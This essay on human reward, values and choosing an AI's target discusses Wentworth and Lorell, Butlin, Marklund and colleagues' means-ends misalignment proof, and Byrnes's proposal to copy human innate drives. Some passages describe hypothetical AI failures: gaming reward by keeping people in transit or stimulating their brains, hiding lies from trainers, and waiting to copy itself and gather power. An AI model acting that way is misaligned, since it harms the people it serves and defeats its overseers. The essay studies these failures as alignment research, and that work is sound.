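The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell note that people sometimes say they thought they wanted something, tried it, and found it disappointing. These people seem to be reporting a mistaken belief about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people hold many beliefs about their own values, and that the brain uses reward as evidence for or against them. Reward would then be evidence about values, roughly as a thermometer reading is evidence about a fever.

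They illustrate this with escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A woman tries some without knowing what they are and enjoys the taste, so she raises her estimate of how much she values them. Then someone tells her what she is eating. She pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate. Someone else tells her that escamoles are very healthy. She feels no reward at this, but she already values health, so her estimate goes up. Later she reflects that she has a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth, which would have disgusted her whatever her values were. So she partly reverses the cut she made out of disgust, though she may still feel disgusted.

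Statisticians call the last step explaining away. A wet pavement suggests that it rained, but less strongly once you learn that the sprinkler was on. To put invented numbers on the woman's case, suppose she begins by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that eating larvae is against her values, in which case the thought would certainly disgust her. She also thinks there is an even chance that she has a fixed aversion to insects, which would cause disgust 80 per cent of the time. Once she feels the disgust, the chance that eating larvae is against her values becomes

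$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.2}{0.52} \approx 0.38$$

If she then becomes certain that she has the aversion, the 0.5 in the formula becomes 1, and the chance falls to 0.2 / 0.84, or about 0.24, which is close to where she began.

Explaining away also gives people a reason to disregard the reward from an electrode. If a woman knows that a current is causing her reward signal, the current fully explains the signal, so the signal is no evidence that she values lying in bed with a wire in her head. By contrast, Everitt and Hutter's agent, which also treats reward as evidence, tampers with its sensor because it still trusts the sensor afterwards. A man who feels pleasure when he hurts people can, like the woman, explain the reward away by attributing it to a quirk of his brain, and conclude that he doesn't value cruelty.

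But the woman's enjoyment of the taste presumably has a built-in cause too. If she explains away her disgust because evolution gave it to her, it seems she must also explain away her enjoyment to be consistent, and soon she has no evidence left. Some readers of Wentworth and Lorell asked how a person can know that a hard-wired reaction isn't one of her values. Knowing what caused the reaction isn't enough to answer this. The woman must already think that enjoyment is a better guide to food than disgust, and she didn't get that opinion from the enjoyment or the disgust.

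### What is the evidence about?

Wentworth and Lorell claim that people reason as though their values existed whether or not anyone measured them, as a temperature does. They don't claim that values actually exist in this way. Wentworth compares values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but a viewer can still predict that a brown spot on it will be there in the next shot. If half the screen turns blue, she concludes that the television is faulty, not that half the apple has turned into a blue square. If the apple slowly changes into a different one, she can say that the apple has changed, as people's values sometimes do.

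One critic thinks that the woman learned something about escamoles and nothing about her values. On this view, a teenager who gives up an ideal has changed his values as he matured, rather than discovered what he valued all along. People describe themselves in both ways, saying "I never really wanted to be a lawyer" but also "I used to care about that". Wentworth and Lorell's theory allows for both, but it needs some way to tell which is true of a given person.

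Another critic objects to the blue screen analogy because values have no equivalent of the real apple to check against. Suppose a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill. He could decide that the illness has disrupted his reward signals, or that he values singing only when he is well. Both explanations fit everything he has ever felt, so the critic argues that nobody can show which is correct. The same problem arises with Nozick's experience machine, which some people reject with horror and others would happily enter if they could forget having done so.

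Wentworth replies that useful quantities can be slightly indefinite. In a standard statistical model of a gas, someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be a little uncertain about the temperature. In the same way, two people with similar rewards might reach different conclusions about their values because their brains started with different assumptions. The comparison is limited, because the uncertainty about the gas is tiny, while the people who disagree about the machine would live completely different lives. The reply also counts against the claim that reward and values are the same, because if two people can have the same rewards and different values, then values depend on something besides reward. In Wentworth's version, they also depend on the assumptions people use to interpret reward.

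### Butlin's test for an AI's target

People who build an AI to serve someone have to decide what it should aim at, even if the philosophy is unsettled. Butlin proposes testing any candidate target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Because philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, he suggests two rough checks. The first is whether a high-scoring life would contain the things philosophers commonly list as good, such as happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. The second is to be wary of a target that would give a high score to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

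A hedonist will reject the second check. But if pleasure and reward differ, as Berridge's and Dayan's work suggests, she also has reason to doubt that an AI should aim at reward.

The test is about high scores because a capable AI would push its target far beyond the range of ordinary life, where two things that usually go together can stop doing so. Heylighen (2026) connects this with Goodhart's law in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. The law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, universities that judge scientists by their number of publications get more papers, but many are fragmentary or repetitive.

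Suppose an AI looks after a retired teacher who lives alone. He quarrelled with his brother ten years ago and dreads speaking to him, though on reflection he would want to make peace. The AI can do one of three things, which we can score in three ways with invented numbers:

| What the AI could do | Reward he would get | His forecast now | How far he would endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help him make up with his brother | 6 | 1 | 9 |
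| Provide admiring artificial companions | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Stimulate his reward system | 10 | −9 | 0 |

Each column favours a different action, so the designers' choice of target decides what happens to him.

### Aiming at the reward signal

An AI that maximised the teacher's reward might at first care for him well, treating his pain, cooking for him and finding him company. But Mineault and colleagues point out that food, unlike water, never quite stops being rewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame obesity partly on this and on how easy it is to buy very tasty food. The AI would have a strong reason to keep his kitchen full of it. Once it could safely stimulate his brain, it would do that instead, and the target would fail both of Butlin's checks.

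The AI could go wrong even sooner if it judged its success by dopamine. Herd notes that four food pellets produce a strong dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a response only about 40% as strong in one that has recently had ten. To get strong responses, the AI could keep the teacher from ever having anything much better than what it planned to give him next.

The designers might tell the AI to count only rewards from real meals and real company. This would rule out the electrode, but they would be correcting the reward function with their own opinion of what he should be rewarded for. They would also have to explain to the AI why artificial admirers don't count as company, even though his brain responds to them.

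Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests a deeper reason for the failure. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are compared with one another, while reward only strengthens whatever led to it. The size of a trainer's reward for putting rubbish in the bin therefore needn't reflect how much she wants the floor clean.

The same may be true of people. Sotala describes simulations by Singh and colleagues in which artificial agents couldn't increase their fitness during the first half of their lives. The most successful reward functions still rewarded them for practising simple skills early in life, because they needed those skills later. A commenter on Herd's essay compares such rewards, which evolution produced, to a trail of breadcrumbs that is useful only because of where it leads. An AI that maximised these rewards for an adult would keep that person at childhood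 activities, such as playing with building blocks, that no longer served their purpose.

### Aiming at learned forecasts

The teacher's value function assigns stimulation −9, so an AI that followed his forecasts would leave his brain alone. Sotala suggests that such an AI might first find out what rewards the teacher, then map his concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For an outcome he had never considered, it could estimate how much reward he would get from living that way and use that to predict how much he would come to value it.

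That last step could lead the AI back to the electrode, because a man under stimulation would soon value it highly. Sotala therefore proposes that the AI also judge its own actions by the person's values. If he would not approve of the AI rewriting his brain, it mustn't do so. This should protect him from surgery, but it protects him less well from slow changes he would not notice. He might not object to cheerful companions today, but after three years with them he might have stopped thinking about his brother.

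His forecasts can also be wrong. He rates the reconciliation at 1 because he expects an argument, much as Marge, Pober's dinner guest, expected to hate frog legs. An AI that deferred to his forecasts would never suggest phoning his brother. An AI that corrected them would have to decide which experiences correct a forecast and which corrupt it. Talking to his brother and having an electric current run through his brain would both raise a low score, and we can't tell from the scores why only the conversation should count.

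### Mistaking means for ends

An AI that treated forecasts as rewards would also make the mistake of keeping the man at the bakery in the queue. He forecasts 9 while he waits, because the pastry is one step away, and the AI would score 9 for every moment he stood there. If it let him eat, it would score 10 once, and then he would go home.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small confusion of this kind can be enough to cause misalignment. We can illustrate the three situations in their example with a woman who spends about 100 days at home saving up for a trip, then one miserable day travelling and one day with her sister overseas. The rewards are 0 for each day at home, −1 for travelling and 100 for seeing her sister. If she goes as often as she can, she gets 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day.

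Suppose an AI has learned her reward function correctly, except that it assigns +5 to the travelling day because she always seems keen to set off. It calculates that the whole cycle brings 105 in 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while a day in transit brings 5. It therefore keeps her in transit forever, which gives her a true average of −1 a day, the worst possible result.

In general, let $r$ be what she really wants for its own sake, and let $V$ be how well placed she is to get it. An AI confuses means with ends when, after any rescaling, it has learned

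$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $\beta$ (beta) is the degree of confusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the three-situation example, however small a share of $V$ gets into the mixture, the AI ends up at the worst result if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again.

Marklund and colleagues also show how an ordinary training method can cause the confusion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that the common methods assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well. In one of them, people choose between short clips of behaviour, and the AI assumes they chose the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip leaves things. Someone who prefers a clip of a traveller boarding a plane to one of her unpacking again probably does so because boarding leads to the trip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips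 show single steps and people choose in this way, then with enough data the method learns $V$ instead of $r$. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

In a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an AI had to use a ladder to reach a key. The reward function it had learned from people gave a high reward for climbing, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value the early successes might keep patients at one minute, because a patient who got better would leave.

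The proof covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. The danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and some step towards it is unpleasant or useless in itself but easy to repeat. If engineers know which steps are only means, they can reward the AI for progress and take the reward back when the step is over, as the brain does with the taste of a sweet drink in Dayan's theory. The woman's AI would then gain 5 when she set off and lose it when she arrived, and would gain nothing by keeping her in the airport. But an AI that learns from people's choices has to work out which steps are means, and the choices alone may not show this.

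### Aiming at what a person would endorse

An AI that aimed at what the teacher would endorse on reflection would help him make peace with his brother. It would also keep him out of the experience machine if he is one of the many people who would refuse it. But this target doesn't always pass Butlin's test. With the same target, an AI would help the utilitarian at the flooding mine open the drain, and she would die. That seems to be a limit of the test. What is good for a person can differ from what the person values, and when it does, an AI's designers may have to decide which the AI should serve.

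The larger difficulty is that nobody has a finished set of reflective values for an AI to read. The AI would have to predict what values a person would reach through reflection, and these may depend on the order in which the person considers questions. Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of someone to whom abortion feels wrong when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. Such a person goes back and forth until one side feels stronger. The losing intuition may then weaken and have less influence on the next question.

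Sotala suggests that if a person could reasonably end up with any of several sets of values, an AI might nudge them towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, as long as their present values allowed it. This seems risky. Suppose the teacher could come to value either solitude or family life. The AI would steer him towards solitude because it is easier to provide, and his permission would mean little if he couldn't see where the nudges were leading.

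An AI also needs to know the reasons behind a value to apply it to something new. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, without limit. Once there were aeroplanes, this rule made it a trespass to fly over someone's land. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. An AI that had recorded only that landowners preferred to own everything overhead would have grounded the planes, but one that understood what they wanted the land for could have predicted that most of them would lose little by letting planes fly over it.

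The teacher's reflective values also include views about how he wants to be helped. He might agree, after thinking about it, that he should eat fewer sweets, but still object to an AI that locked the cupboard. An AI that got his diet right but ignored his wish to decide for himself would have misunderstood his values. The AI therefore has a reason to ask him, and to prefer actions he can undo.

Heylighen doubts that anyone could write such values down completely. A shopper may care about price, safety, beauty, durability and other things without knowing how to weigh them, or even that some of them matter to her. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal usually means keeping many linked quantities within acceptable limits. An AI with an incomplete picture of someone's values should follow this approach, because it is less likely to sacrifice what it has overlooked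 if it isn't maximizing a single number. Heylighen also calls a complete utility function physically impossible to compute. Even if he is right, a partial one could still help an AI see that the teacher prefers his brother to an electrode.

### Finding the reward function in the brain

The human reward function may be useful even if no AI should maximise it. Mineault and colleagues want to know its exact mathematical form and describe three ways to look for it. Researchers could trace the wiring that feeds the brain's reward circuits, which is most practical in flies and mice. They could infer rewards from behaviour, using recordings of brain activity to narrow down the answer. Or they could calculate rewards from prediction errors by rearranging the learning formula:

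$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

In our example, when the man first joined the bakery queue, the error was 3.1, and his forecasts were 5 for the shop front and 9 for the queue. The reward was therefore 3.1 + 5 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, which is correct because queuing isn't rewarding. In a real brain, a researcher would have to measure the forecasts as well as the error, and Mineault and colleagues warn that dopamine signals are varied and depend on the body's state.

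A model that matches brain data well may not reveal what the brain is trying to achieve. Mineault and colleagues cite a study that compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts. A model trained to predict the next word matched the activity as well as one trained to translate German into English. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour, rather than brain data, have so far worked only in small, simplified situations.

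A young songbird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when it sings better than expected and less when it sings worse. The bird's brain evidently compares each attempt with a learned standard and passes the result to much older reward circuits. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may acquire aesthetic and cultural rewards in a similar way. If so, a scan of an adult's reward system would pick up some of her learned values along with the inborn ones. The scan would then be a better guide to what she cares about, but only because her values had already changed her rewards. It still wouldn't show which of these rewards she would endorse.

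### Designing rewards for an AI

Byrnes wants to study human reward for a different reason. He plans to give an AI edited versions of human innate drives. He estimates that about 96 per cent of the brain's volume learns from scratch during a person's life. He thinks researchers are more likely to understand the simpler, mostly inborn circuits that supply the rewards than everything an adult has learned.

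Byrnes believes that copying the drives behind compassion and fairness would avoid a fault in current AI reward functions, nearly all of which score only outward behaviour. A trainer who punishes an AI for lying can punish only the lies she detects, so the AI may learn not to get caught. He expects a capable AI trained this way to behave well in the laboratory while waiting for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather power.

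Human social drives seem to work differently. Most people would feel bad about pressing a button that hurt distant aliens, even if they could never meet the aliens or suffer any consequences. Byrnes explains this, like Approval Reward, by saying that a thought alone can be rewarding or unpleasant. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people when they are physically present and mostly stops adjusting that recognition when they are not. Someone who gains by cheating an absent friend therefore doesn't gradually learn that absent friends don't matter.

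Pausing learning in this way might also help prevent an AI from exploiting mistakes in its reward function. An AI that kept adjusting its motives to fit its rewards could discover that threatening people's families reliably gets good ratings from them. But an AI that stops learning too soon may keep whatever motives it happens to have at that point. People who take naltrexone so that opioids will stop being rewarding show why this worries Byrnes. They see themselves as protecting what they care about, but an engineer who had written their reward function would see learners who had rejected it and started changing it.

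Nobody has yet turned Byrnes's ideas into a reward function that would make a powerful AI safe. One reader suggested that researchers could search for good reward functions by letting simulated agents interact. Byrnes replied that a search is useless if every option it covers produces a dangerous AI, so researchers need a better theory first. Even then, they would have to set the strength of each drive by trial and error, and in humans, drives that are too strong or too weak cause serious psychological trouble. Mineault and colleagues add that people still go to war and favour their own group despite their social drives. An AI with drives copied from humans could differ from us in whom it counts as its own group, and Byrnes mentions that it might feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans.
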